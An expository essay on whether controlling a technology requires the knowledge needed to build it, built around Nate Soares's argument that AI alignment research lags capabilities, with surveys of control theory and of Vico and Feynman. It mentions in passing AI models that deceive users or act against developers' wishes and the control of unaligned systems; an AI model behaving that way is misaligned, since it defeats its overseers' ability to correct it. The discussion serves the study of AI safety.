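# Whether understanding enough to control a technology requires understanding enough to build it

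## The argument and its premises

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) doubt that a society worried about a new technology could fund research on controlling it while holding back research on building it, so that the means of control were ready first. They argue that the understanding needed to steer a powerful system is mostly the same as the understanding needed to build it, so research on control cannot get ahead of efforts to build the system and may even speed them up. Their argument is about AI, but its premises are general claims about knowledge. If the premises hold for AI, one would expect to see signs of them in the history of aircraft, reactors and weapons too.

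Researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked inside one of their language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own) and found combinations of artificial neurons that corresponded to concepts a person would recognise. One combination represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses this experiment in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to show that understanding how a model works gives people new ways to intervene in it. Similar methods might one day allow researchers to find and weaken whatever disposes a model to deceive its users. But researchers who understood a model that well might also notice where its computations are inefficient or interfere with each other. Fixing those problems would make the model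 more powerful without changing its aims.

AI researchers call the two kinds of gain *alignment* and *capabilities*. Alignment is making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Capabilities are what the system can do, whatever its aim. A model that writes excellent computer viruses against its developers' wishes has a capability but lacks alignment. The bridge experiment belongs to *interpretability*, a field in which researchers try to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal computations.

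### Soares's statement of the argument

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing disaster. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) predicts that if interpretability research showed in detail how a large language model computes its answers, it would reveal a mess of coincidences and hacks that happen to work. He argues that people would have to untangle this mess to aim the system at a goal they chose. But a tangled system is presumably also inefficient, error-prone and sometimes self-defeating, so untangling it will also help it reach accurate conclusions faster and more reliably. The work that gives people a chance of aligning the system therefore also makes it more capable.

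He also guesses that the first big gains in capability will come before the first big gains in alignment, because it is probably easier to see that a system is doing something stupid than to see that it is pointed in the wrong direction. If so, alignment will always be "in catch-up mode", because whenever people try to work out how to aim their AI better, someone nearby will use a few of their insights to make AI more powerful. He expects the same problem with using AI systems as assistants in alignment research, since they would be useful for capabilities research long before they were useful for alignment.

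Soares hedges most of this with "probably" and "my guess", and he allows an exception. If an AI already corrects its own flaws and improves its own architecture, people who can read its workings might find nothing left to improve but still see that its aims are wrong. He thinks it would be too late by then. He also allows that an unusually impressive theoretical triumph could put alignment ahead of capabilities. Short of that, he recommends that people stop building more powerful AI, because alignment research done during a pause would still advance both alignment and capabilities.

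He did not set the reasoning out in numbered steps, but it takes four premises to reach his conclusion.

1. *Model premise.* Reliable control of a powerful system takes a model of how it works.
2. *Overlap premise.* The model that lets one steer a system is largely the model that lets one build or improve it.
3. *Order premise.* Shared understanding yields gains in power sooner than gains in control.
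4. *Access premise.* What control researchers learn reaches the builders.

*Conclusion.* Control research stays behind the builders, because its findings help them at least as soon as they help control.

Control researchers look inside the machine because of the model premise. If they could do their whole job from outside, by watching what the system does and correcting it, they would have nothing about its workings to pass on. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the ultimate promise of interpretability for safety as "understanding leads to control". Under the model premise, understanding is also a requirement, because nothing else reliably leads to control.

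If the overlap premise holds, the findings are also valuable to people who have no interest in control. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) comes close to stating the premise when it says that models people do not understand are harder to use, harder to improve and riskier to rely on. The same research could help builders improve a model and help those trying to control it reduce the risk of relying on it. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) argues that a partial understanding of how their models work would let the large AI companies spot inefficiencies in them and give the companies better tools for judging whether a proposed improvement works.

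The argument also needs the order premise, because two groups can use the same knowledge but benefit from it at different times. Suppose that every insight into how a system works helped control within a month but helped builders only after ten years. The overlap would be complete, yet control research would still put control ahead of building.

The access premise concerns people and institutions. An insight that is kept secret doesn't speed up anyone else's work, and Soares has at times recommended secrecy. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, from the spring of 2023, he urged interpretability researchers to keep their work closed insofar as it could significantly advance capabilities, and to share it within a network of people committed to not using it that way. He did not think the field was close to such insights yet, and he granted that secrecy would slow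 down research he wanted to see grow. MIRI had already gone further with its own research. Its *2018 update our new research directions* announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. MIRI was worried about feeding capabilities research, but it also wanted to work faster and to think without an audience. Policies like these presuppose that the access premise holds by default but that people can make it false with effort.

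Two of the premises contain words of degree, "largely" and "sooner", and Soares claims only that the pattern holds for *most* potentially useful alignment research. Refuting the argument would therefore take a substantial series of discoveries that helped people control the technology without helping them build it, not just one.

Other arguments reach similar conclusions by different reasoning. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment work speeds up the builders by making their products sellable. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to shape its later ones. It made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press to accept, and ChatGPT's success then drew enormous sums of money into building stronger systems. None of this required a better understanding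 of the model's internals, so the argument could succeed even if the overlap premise failed. Another argument that doesn't need the overlap premise is that nobody can know how to control a technology before it is invented. People who hold this view need not care whether control research helps builders, because they think little worthwhile control research can be done until the builders have finished.

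### Control, building and understanding

Much of the disagreement over the argument depends on what its main words mean. *Control* here means keeping a system's behaviour within intended bounds, including in untested conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, defines it more loosely in its glossary as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. An off switch partly meets the looser definition but falls far short of the stricter one, just as brakes without a steering wheel let a driver stop a car but not steer it.

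The clause about untried conditions is demanding, and an example from Soares's essay shows why he wants it. Suppose people are thinking of making a man called Bob the dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still overpower him, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he will do with an army. Similarly, a long record of good behaviour in the laboratory does not by itself amount to control of a system that will later have options it never had there. Soares thinks that getting from such a record to control requires trusting a theory of what goes on inside the system.

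Control is also not quite the same as alignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that alignment with the developers' intentions is enough for control but not necessary for it, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable and sufficient safety measures might keep an unaligned one under control. Whether such measures can be sufficient for very capable systems is disputed. Soares argues about alignment. Replacing "alignment" with "control" makes the conclusion more ambitious, since it must then cover external safety measures as well as good aims, and the model premise has to provide most of the extra support.

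The overlap premise also depends on what "alignment" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds one current usage in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. In that sense, aligning a system means improving its ability to carry out tasks, so the overlap premise is true by definition. The argument is substantive only if a more capable system could lack alignment. Soares says explicitly that he means the aims a system pursues, not its manners.

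*Understanding* a system means having a model of it that is good enough to predict what it will do in new conditions and what would change if somebody altered a part. Understanding comes in degrees. Amodei says that people understand the principles of economies, snowflakes and human brain development, but not the details. Soares sets a demanding standard for AI, under which people who understood today's systems could predict a model's odd failures before seeing them. They could also write small programs by hand that do part of what a trained model does and that no programmer previously knew how to write.

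*Building* means creating a working system or making one more powerful, either by design or by recipe. Someone who builds by design can explain why each part is there and what would happen without it, while someone who builds by recipe follows steps that have worked before, as bakers did when they made good bread for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was.

Present-day AI is closer to the bakery. Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that developers grow these systems more than they build them. Developers choose a general architecture, a broad kind of data and a training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses a species and puts up a trellis, and the mechanisms that do the thinking then form by themselves. A comment under Soares's essay compares modern machine learning to ancient cookery and medicine, though the cooks had centuries of experience to draw on. *Chris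 Olah's views on AGI safety* describes his hope that better tools for looking inside models would replace trial and error with what he calls deliberate design, in which engineers know why their models work and so know more about how they fail.

On the overlap premise, Soares claims that builders could *use* the model that control researchers are after if someone gave it to them. They do not *need* it if they can get by with a recipe, and Soares agrees that the fastest path to stronger AI probably sheds little light on how the systems work. Similarly, a baker can make bread without knowing any chemistry, but may make more of it after learning some.

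### Shared, build-only and control-only knowledge

What people have to know in order to build a machine and what they have to know in order to control it can be divided into three parts. For a car the division might look like this:

- *Shared knowledge:* how the grip of the tyres changes with speed, load and a wet road; how the pull of the engine responds to the throttle.
- *Build-only knowledge:* how to cast an engine block; which alloy survives in an exhaust valve; how to put a gearbox together at a price people will pay.
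- *Control-only knowledge:* how long a tired driver takes to react; how much room to leave behind a lorry; how to tell a real skid from a faulty sensor.

Whether a piece of knowledge is needed for building, for control or for both depends on the purpose. Both the engineer who chooses a car's suspension and the engineer who programs the system that prevents skids need to understand tyre grip. If the aim were only to keep cars below walking pace in a car park, the controller would not need most of what is known about grip.

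MIRI's 2018 update uses two comparisons to sort AI research along these lines. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound for each number, which guarantees a limit on the error in every answer. Someone who discovers this method learns how to keep a calculation within bounds, but nothing about how to make calculations faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it cannot sort pictures of cats by itself and an engineer can write a program that does so without thinking much about probability. MIRI thought that a successful theory of alignment could plausibly resemble either one, and that it was very difficult to tell in advance which ideas a given insight might lead to. Five years later, Soares expected most of the useful work to resemble probability theory.

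A long control-only list has both an advantage and a drawback for control researchers. They can do and publish the work on it without helping builders, but they have to finish that work, while builders can ignore it. A long build-only list is more clearly good for control researchers, because it keeps builders busy with problems that control research does nothing to solve.

### Three strengths of the claim

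People who say that controlling a technology requires understanding enough to build it may mean any of three things. The strict claim is that control requires everything that building requires, so no knowledge is needed only for building. The overlap premise is the more modest claim that builders and controllers need much of the same knowledge, though each may also need some that the other doesn't. The order premise is about when knowledge becomes useful and to whom. It requires that builders and controllers share some knowledge, but not that they know nearly the same things.

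The strict claim can be false while the catch-up argument's conclusion is true. Nobody needs to know how to keep tens of thousands of chips cool in order to study whether a language model is deceiving its users, so some knowledge is needed only to build AI. But suppose an interpretability team publishes a finding in March, builders use it in June to train a stronger model, and another two years pass before anyone turns it into a reliable test for deception. If most findings go that way, control research stays behind, even though it doesn't require knowing how to cool the chips.

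The strict claim can also be true when control comes before construction. Suppose only people who could design every part of a reactor could run it safely. By the time they knew how to control it, they would know how to build it, but they could still delay construction until the operating rules were ready. In cases like this, control lags because builders do not wait. Amodei wants them to wait, at least briefly. He argues that if democracies had a clear lead in AI, they could use part of it to let interpretability mature before moving on to the most powerful systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related point with a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends the range of systems that people can handle safely while other research advances the frontier of AI capabilities. Restraint at the frontier gives safety researchers more time at every level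 of capability, however much the two kinds of research overlap.

A large overlap between the knowledge needed to control a technology and the knowledge needed to build it also doesn't determine whether controllers or builders benefit first. An airline can use a study of how cracks spread in metal to decide which wings to inspect next week, but it may be years before the same study helps a designer make a lighter wing.

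## Whether a controller needs a model of what it controls

The model premise is that reliably controlling a powerful system requires a model of how it works. Control theorists have been trying to prove claims of this kind since 1970. They study the mathematics of keeping something on target, such as a room at 20 °C or an aircraft at a chosen height, despite outside influences. They call the thing being controlled the *plant* and the device or person acting on it the *controller* or *regulator*.

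Several theorems conclude that a good controller must contain a model, but they differ over what counts as a model and what it is a model of. It also matters whether the controller has the model or the person who designed it does. A thermostat may contain nothing that resembles a house, even if the engineer who chose its settings knew a great deal about houses. The model premise is about people, since it requires researchers who want to control an AI system to understand how it works.

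### The good regulator theorem

The most famous of these results is the *good regulator theorem*. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, imagined a system in some state S, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. A regulator makes a response R, which may depend on S and may also involve chance. S and R together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it made the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measured by entropy:

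H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes z, and p(z) is the probability of z. Entropy is zero when the same outcome happens every time and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose a gardener looks after a greenhouse in a place where a third of the days are cold, a third mild and a third hot. The gardener can light the heater, do nothing or open the vents. If the right response to each kind of day brings the greenhouse to 20 °C, a gardener who always makes that response gets the same temperature every day, so the entropy of the outcome is zero.

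The proof has two steps. First, an optimal regulator always produces the same outcome in a given state. Suppose the gardener tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to light the heater, so that some cold days end at 20 °C and others at 5 °C. The gardener could instead always produce whichever of the two temperatures is already more common over the year. This would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided and so lower its entropy, which means the coin-tossing gardener was not optimal. Second, if two responses to the same state lead to the same outcome, the gardener can always use one of them without changing the entropy. The resulting regulator has exactly one response to each state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

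Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h". They concede that a regulator can choose at random between equally good responses and be just as successful without being a model, though it would be "unnecessarily complex". The theorem therefore covers only the simplest optimal regulators.

This is a very weak notion of a model. If the greenhouse were so well insulated that it stayed at 20 °C without help, the gardener's best policy would be to do nothing. That policy is a function of the weather, since it assigns one response to each state, so a gardener who did nothing would count as a model of the weather. The proof also lets the regulator respond directly to the true state, so the regulator never has to work out what the state is. Finally, low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A heater that kept the greenhouse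 at 70 °C in all weathers would score perfectly, but the tomatoes would die.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) credits earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth with noticing that Conant and Ashby's theorem does not establish what its title claims. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Wentworth objected that making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from limited information. Conant and Ashby's argument shows at most that the best regulator behaves like one that first works out the system's state and then responds to it.

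Wentworth also repaired the theorem by changing the problem so that information comes in two rounds, and the regulator has to store whatever it needs from the first round before the second arrives. A harbour master, for example, might read the instruments in the morning, write the shortest useful note, and have only that note when ships radio for advice in the afternoon. If only the ferry ever calls, the note just has to record whether it can sail. But suppose many kinds of ship might call, and whenever two sets of readings justify different beliefs about the sea, at least one of those ships should get different advice. The note then has to distinguish those two sets, or the harbour master will eventually give bad advice. Distinguishing readings that justify the same beliefs would only make the note longer. The shortest adequate note therefore records, in some code, how probable each state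 of the sea is given the readings.

That is a model in the ordinary sense, and the harbour master needs it because many different questions might come up. A controller with one fixed task may not need anything like it. Control in the strict sense has to work in untried conditions, so it is more like advising any ship that arrives than advising the ferry.

### The internal model principle

Engineers who design controllers rely on a different result, the *internal model principle*. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it in the 1970s for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states informally that a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track. These signals may include a moving target and any disturbances the controller must cancel. Engineers call the process that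 generates them the *exosystem*.

Consider a ship's autopilot that steers by the difference between the ship's heading and the intended one. In a steady crosswind, the rudder has to stay at an angle to keep the ship on course. Once the ship is on course the error is zero, so the autopilot no longer receives any input, yet it must go on producing the right rudder angle. An *integrator* makes this possible. It adds up the error over time, and when the error stops, the total stays where it was. (Early steam-engine governors had no integrator, so an engine settled at a slightly lower speed when its load increased.)

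If waves push the ship from side to side in a regular rhythm, the autopilot needs an oscillator of the same frequency, because a constant rudder angle will not cancel them. A disturbance that follows a polynomial of degree N requires a chain of N + 1 integrators for each error the controller must remove, according to *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026). In each case, the controller contains a working copy of the process that produces the disturbance.

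Wonham derives this from four assumptions. The whole system settles into a regular pattern from any starting state; the error is exactly zero once it has settled; outside input affects the controller only when there is an error; and different states of the exosystem correspond to different behaviour in the controller. The controller therefore runs on its own whenever the error is zero, and its motion faithfully copies the exosystem's. Wonham also argues that the controller must use feedback from the error if regulation has to stay perfect when the system's parameters change.

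The autopilot's model represents the wind and waves, not the ship. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* explains that Francis and Wonham's theorem requires the same controller to keep working under arbitrary changes to the plant, which here is the ship. Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, divide the designer's job into building a copy of the exosystem (here, the wind and waves) into the controller and making the loop of controller and plant stable. The second task requires the designer to know something about the ship. In an example from a Purdue course handout, the error grows without limit because the loop is unstable.

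The principle applies only when the error has to vanish completely. An ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator, as Ruffini (2025) points out in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. It lets the temperature wander between two limits and never regulates it exactly, but people still heat their homes with it. Two papers also raise doubts about how general the principle is. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) warns that its version of the condition may be too strong for a controller that has disturbances to cancel but no target signal to follow. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), by Manuel Baltieri and colleagues, calls one of the standard assumptions "rather difficult to motivate".

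A further limitation, which matters more for dangerous systems, is that the principle guarantees where the error ends up but, as *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* notes, reveals little about how large the error gets on the way. Conant and Ashby had a similar complaint about all control that works from errors. A cow's brain has a centre that generates more heat when the blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. The cow also has sensors in its skin that detect cold air before the air affects its blood. Acting before an error occurs requires some knowledge of what causes errors, so a controller needs that knowledge if the first error would be fatal.

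### What the engineer has to know about the plant

A simple example shows how much knowledge of the plant it takes to make the loop stable. Let y be a quantity such as the temperature of a room, and suppose it changes at the rate

y′ = −ay + bu + d

Here u is the setting of the heater, b is the heater's effect, and d is a constant disturbance such as a draught. The constant a describes how y changes when left alone. If a is positive, y drifts back towards a resting level after a disturbance. If a is negative, any departure from that level grows.

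Suppose a is positive and an engineer wants y to reach a target r. Integral control changes the heater setting at a rate proportional to the error, so u′ = k(r − y), where k is a number the engineer chooses. Differentiating the first equation and substituting for u′ gives

y″ + ay′ + bky = bkr

The system settles to a steady state exactly when a and bk are both positive. There u stops changing, which can happen only if y = r. The engineer therefore needs to know only the sign of b, which is whether turning the heater up makes the room warmer or colder. The heater setting ends up at (ar − d)/b, which depends on a, b and d, but nobody had to measure any of them. *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), a set of lecture slides from Lund University's engineering faculty, LTH, calls this "the magic of integral action" and extends it to nonlinear systems, provided that the loop is stable.

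Without knowing more about the plant, the engineer may choose a k that makes y overshoot and oscillate before it settles. If a and b are both 1, setting k to 0.25 brings y from rest to the target as quickly as integral control can without overshooting. Setting k to 100 also brings y to the target eventually, but y first overshoots by about 85 per cent and then oscillates. To keep y within bounds on the way, the engineer needs at least rough values of a and b.

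Now suppose a is negative. Integral control alone fails for every k, because the term ay′ in the equation drives the motion instead of damping it. The engineer has to add a response proportional to the present error, with a gain K:

u = K(r − y) + k∫(r − y)dt

The loop then obeys

y″ + (a + bK)y′ + bky = bkr

and is stable only if a + bK is positive as well as bk. If b is positive, K has to be greater than |a|/b. With a = −2 and b = 0.5, for example, K must exceed 4. The sign of b is no longer enough, but the engineer still doesn't need exact values. Someone who knew only that a was no lower than −3 and b no lower than 0.25 could choose K = 13 and be safe. An automatic controller could even search for a large enough K by raising it until the error began to shrink, though the error would go on growing during the search.

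A delay removes the option of simply choosing a high gain. Let the plant be

y′ = cy + u(t − T)

where c is positive, so that y runs away at the rate c, and each control action takes effect only after a time T. Take the target to be zero and use proportional control, u = −Ky. K has to be greater than c, or the control is too weak to stop the growth. But if K is too large, the corrections are still arriving after y has crossed the target, and they push it further off on the other side. At the upper limit for K, y oscillates at a constant size with some frequency ω. Substituting that oscillation into the plant's equation gives K cos ωT = c and K sin ωT = ω. Dividing the second equation by the first and writing x for ωT gives

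tan x = x/(cT)

Between x = 0 and x = π/2, tan x is greater than x, so the equation has a solution there only if cT is below 1. If cT is 1 or more, no value of K works.

The range of safe gains narrows quickly as cT approaches 1. At cT = 0.1, K can be anything from c to about 15c. The upper limit falls to about 2.5c at cT = 0.5 and about 1.17c at cT = 0.9, where an engineer who misjudged c by 20 per cent could easily choose a gain that failed. Worst-case limits on c and T are enough when the delay is short, but as cT nears 1 the engineer needs accurate values of both.

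A controller with a memory can get past this limit by using a model of the plant. From the latest reading of y and a record of the commands it gave during the last T seconds, it can calculate what y will be when its next command takes effect:

y(t + T) = e^(cT) y(t) + ∫ e^(c(t−s)) u(s) ds

The integral runs from t − T to t. If the controller responds to this forecast instead of the current reading, any K above c works in principle, however long the delay. Of all the controllers in the example, this one supports the model premise most strongly, because a model of the plant itself makes control possible where the simpler rule fails. But the forecast multiplies any error in the reading by e^(cT), which is about 7 when cT is 2 and about 150 when cT is 5. Another set of Lund slides, LTH's *Fundamental Limitations* (2019), lists delays and instability among the limits on linear control that apply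 to any controller design.

None of these controllers requires an explanation of why y behaves as it does. An engineer could find a, b, c and T by nudging the plant and timing its response, without opening it up. The resulting model would predict the plant's behaviour even if nobody understood how the plant worked. It would be reliable only as long as the constants kept their measured values.

### What instability costs

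*Respect the Unstable* (2003), which the control engineer Gunter Stein first gave as a lecture in 1989, quantifies the extra difficulty of controlling unstable systems. The *sensitivity* of a control loop at a given frequency is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback, so feedback helps when the sensitivity is below 1 and makes things worse when it is above 1. Hendrik Bode discovered that the logarithm of the sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, is the same for every controller that stabilises a given system. The total is zero if the system is stable without control, and otherwise it is π times the sum of the rates at which the system's unstable motions grow.

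Stein calls this conserved quantity dirt. An engineer who removes dirt at some frequencies, where the controller suppresses disturbances, has to pile it up at others, where the controller amplifies them. Unstable plants add more dirt. In theory, the engineer could spread it in a thin layer over an infinite range of frequencies, but real hardware behaves predictably only up to a certain frequency, which Stein calls the *available bandwidth*, so the dirt has to fit below that. If the plant diverges at a rate p and the available bandwidth is Ω, averaging over that bandwidth shows that the sensitivity must reach at least e^(πp/Ω) at some frequency.

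A broomstick of length L balanced on a hand falls over at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stein puts the available bandwidth of a human balancer at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12 radians per second, the formula gives a sensitivity of about 2.3 for a 1-metre stick, 4.5 for a 30-centimetre stick and 13 for a 10-centimetre stick. At high sensitivities, small imperfections can make the loop unstable, which is why people can balance brooms but not pencils.

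The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had a similar problem. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds for efficiency, but this left it highly unstable at lower speeds. At worst it diverged at a rate of 6 radians per second, about as fast as a one-foot broomstick balanced on end. The available bandwidth was only about 40 radians per second, because the fuselage began to bend near that frequency and the flight computers could not reliably handle faster signals. Stein calculated that the sensitivity would have to reach about 1.75, which was too high to meet the usual military safety margins. Several teams looked for an acceptable controller, but none found one. The aircraft flew only because it got an exemption from the standard, though it completed 374 test flights without incident.

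The teams had models of the aircraft and sophisticated software that designed controllers from them. Stein blames the software for hiding the problem until late in the project. He found the problem using Bode's law and three numbers: the rate of divergence, the available bandwidth and the range of frequencies over which the aircraft had to perform well. But somebody had to know a lot about the fuselage, the hydraulics and the computers to arrive at the bandwidth figure of 40. So a model with only a few numbers can depend on detailed knowledge of how the machine works.

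An unstable plant also has a point of no return if the controller's strength is limited. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a negative, b positive and no disturbance, u can never exceed U in size. Once y is greater than bU/|a|, the plant pushes outwards harder than the controller can push back. Limits on how fast the controller can act have a similar effect. The Swedish Gripen fighter diverged about half as fast as the X-29, but a prototype crashed in 1989 when its control surfaces could not move as quickly as its control laws required. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but the aircraft had a second accident in 1993 for similar reasons. A further redesign succeeded. Stein sees the same pattern in the Chernobyl reactor, where power ran away no faster than a ten-foot broomstick falls, but still too fast for the control rods.

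Bode's law holds for every controller, so a better model of an unstable plant cannot remove the extra sensitivity to disturbances that the instability causes. But engineers can use a model to see that a plant will be nearly impossible to control, perhaps early enough to change it. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the rate at which the plant diverges.

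### Theorems about agents and their worlds

Researchers have more recently tried to rescue Conant and Ashby's idea with theorems that cover a wider class of systems, including AI. Virgo and colleagues consider an agent and its environment, each of which changes state by fixed rules. Some combinations of their states are good, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its environment. The observer assigns to each state of the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the set. These beliefs change as they should when the agent acts and receives new information.

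The theorem covers every good regulator of this kind, partly because it counts a model that an observer attributes to the regulator. A doorstop keeps a door open, so an observer can attribute to it a belief about the door. That belief never changes, because the doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues accept that such a model is trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with the evidence. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator must start by building a model.

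Ruffini looks for information in the regulator itself. He measures the complexity of a record of the world's behaviour by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Suppose the shortest program for a room's temperature record is 1,000 bits long when the thermostat is off and 200 bits long when it is on, so the regulator simplifies the record by 800 bits. Ruffini considers every pair of world and regulator that could have produced the record, and assumes that each extra bit of program halves a pair's prior probability. He shows that, under this assumption, pairs that share much less than 800 bits of information are very improbable.

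In Ruffini's sense, a regulator contains a model if knowing the regulator lets one describe the world more briefly. An on/off thermostat qualifies, since its settings reflect the facts that heating warms the room and that the room cools slowly. The result assumes a deterministic world with no outside influences. Nobody can calculate the shortest program in general, so in practice one has to estimate its length with file compression. The result also concerns only which explanations are probable, so a particular regulator may contain little information about the world. It can't contain more than its own program holds, so an integral controller with three lines of code can hold at most three lines' worth of information about the system it controls, however well it works.

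Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved stronger results about agents that can pursue many goals. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that performs nearly as well as possible across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that sees the whole state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules never change. The agent's goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or choices between such sequences.

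Suppose that for every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices alone determine an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, and the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. The agent doesn't have to be very reliable, because even if δ is 0.5, a large enough n makes the estimate as accurate as one likes.

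The proof works by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, a robot about to push a stiff door ten times could be asked to choose between two goals: the door opens at most three times, or it opens more than three times. A competent robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. Repeating the question with different numbers in place of three narrows down the probability that a push opens the door. The rules that govern the robot's choices must therefore contain that probability, even if its designers never gave it an explicit model.

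Agents concerned only with the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain any information about the transition probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to succeed.

Real agents rarely see their whole environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of it, choose partly at random and do well only on average. To do well on a range of bets about the future, such an agent must remember enough to tell apart histories that call for different predictions. Researchers can recover all of those predictions by offering the agent bets at a range of odds, but bets at even odds aren't always enough.

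In all of these theorems about capable agents, the AI is the regulator and the model is the AI's model of the world, which may well include the people trying to control the AI. The model premise is about those people's model of the AI, so applying the theorems to it means treating the people as the regulator and the AI as the world they model. Suppose a team of researchers could steer an AI system through almost any long sequence of behaviour nearly as well as anybody could. If the assumptions of Richens and colleagues held, the team's decisions would have to contain accurate predictions of how the system responds to each intervention. A team that only corrected the system's latest answer would not need such predictions.

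The assumptions fit this case badly, because researchers cannot see everything relevant about an AI system's state, and further training changes the rules by which it behaves. Even if the assumptions did fit, researchers would need only a table of probabilities, which they could in principle fill in by trying each intervention many times, without knowing what goes on inside the system. Soares wants them to know what goes on inside because they cannot test some of the most important conditions in advance. An engineer can measure c and T on the ground, but if they change at a speed at which nobody has flown, the engineer could have predicted that only by knowing what they depend on.

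## Whether knowing how to steer a thing is knowing how to make it

An engineer who knows what an aircraft's constants depend on, not just their values on the last test flight, already knows some of what it takes to design an aircraft. Under the overlap premise this is the normal case, because steering and building require largely the same model. Some philosophers have tied knowledge closely to making, which seems to support the premise. Others have tied it to knowing how to bring about changes, which a person can know without being able to make anything. There are also many historical cases of people who could either control a technology or build it, but not both.

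### Maker's knowledge

The best-known statement of the link between knowing and making comes from Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples. In a 1710 book on the ancient wisdom of the Italians, he claimed that the Latin words *verum*, the true, and *factum*, the made, were interchangeable. Daboin reconstructs his reasoning in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*. God understands the world completely because he made all of it. People see nature only from outside, so they can think about it but never fully understand it. Experiments bring them closer, because they can take something to be true of nature when it resembles something they have made. Someone who grows crystals in a dish, for example, knows something about how crystals grow in rock.

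Vico thought people could better understand laws, customs and institutions because people made them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)* notes that he does not seem to have thought these were the only things people could know. But he did treat making as the test of knowledge, whereas René Descartes relied on clear and distinct ideas. Vico objected that a person can be sure of having an idea without knowing what caused it.

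The physicist Richard Feynman wrote "What I cannot create, I do not understand" on his last blackboard at Caltech, which the Caltech Archives preserve in a 1988 photograph. Christina Agapakis writes in Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* that synthetic biologists, who try to engineer living things, quote this line more than any other of his. They take it as a motto for building cells. But Feynman was a theorist, and theorists mostly create derivations. On that reading, a physicist who can derive the tides from the law of gravity understands them without having to physically create them. Nautilus' *What Would Richard Feynman Make of AI Today* offers a more practical reading, in which understanding a thing includes being able to take it apart, rebuild it and know where it would break.

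Neither Vico nor Feynman was talking about control. To draw a conclusion about control from Feynman's line, one has to add that nobody can control a thing without understanding it. It then follows that whoever can control a thing could also create it, which is the strict claim that control takes everything building takes. This argument works only if "understand" means the same in both steps. Astronomers understand eclipses well enough to predict them but could never create one, so Feynman's line needs a more demanding sense of the word, in which only someone who could create a thing understands it. It isn't obvious that controlling a thing requires understanding it in that sense.

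Feynman's own experience shows how much understanding something can differ from being able to create it. He spent a sabbatical year in a biology laboratory, where, according to Agapakis, his gift for thinking through problems helped him less than it did in physics. He did learn to uncap a test tube with one hand while holding a pipette in the other. Much of making things is craft of this kind, which a person can lack despite knowing exactly what is in the tube.

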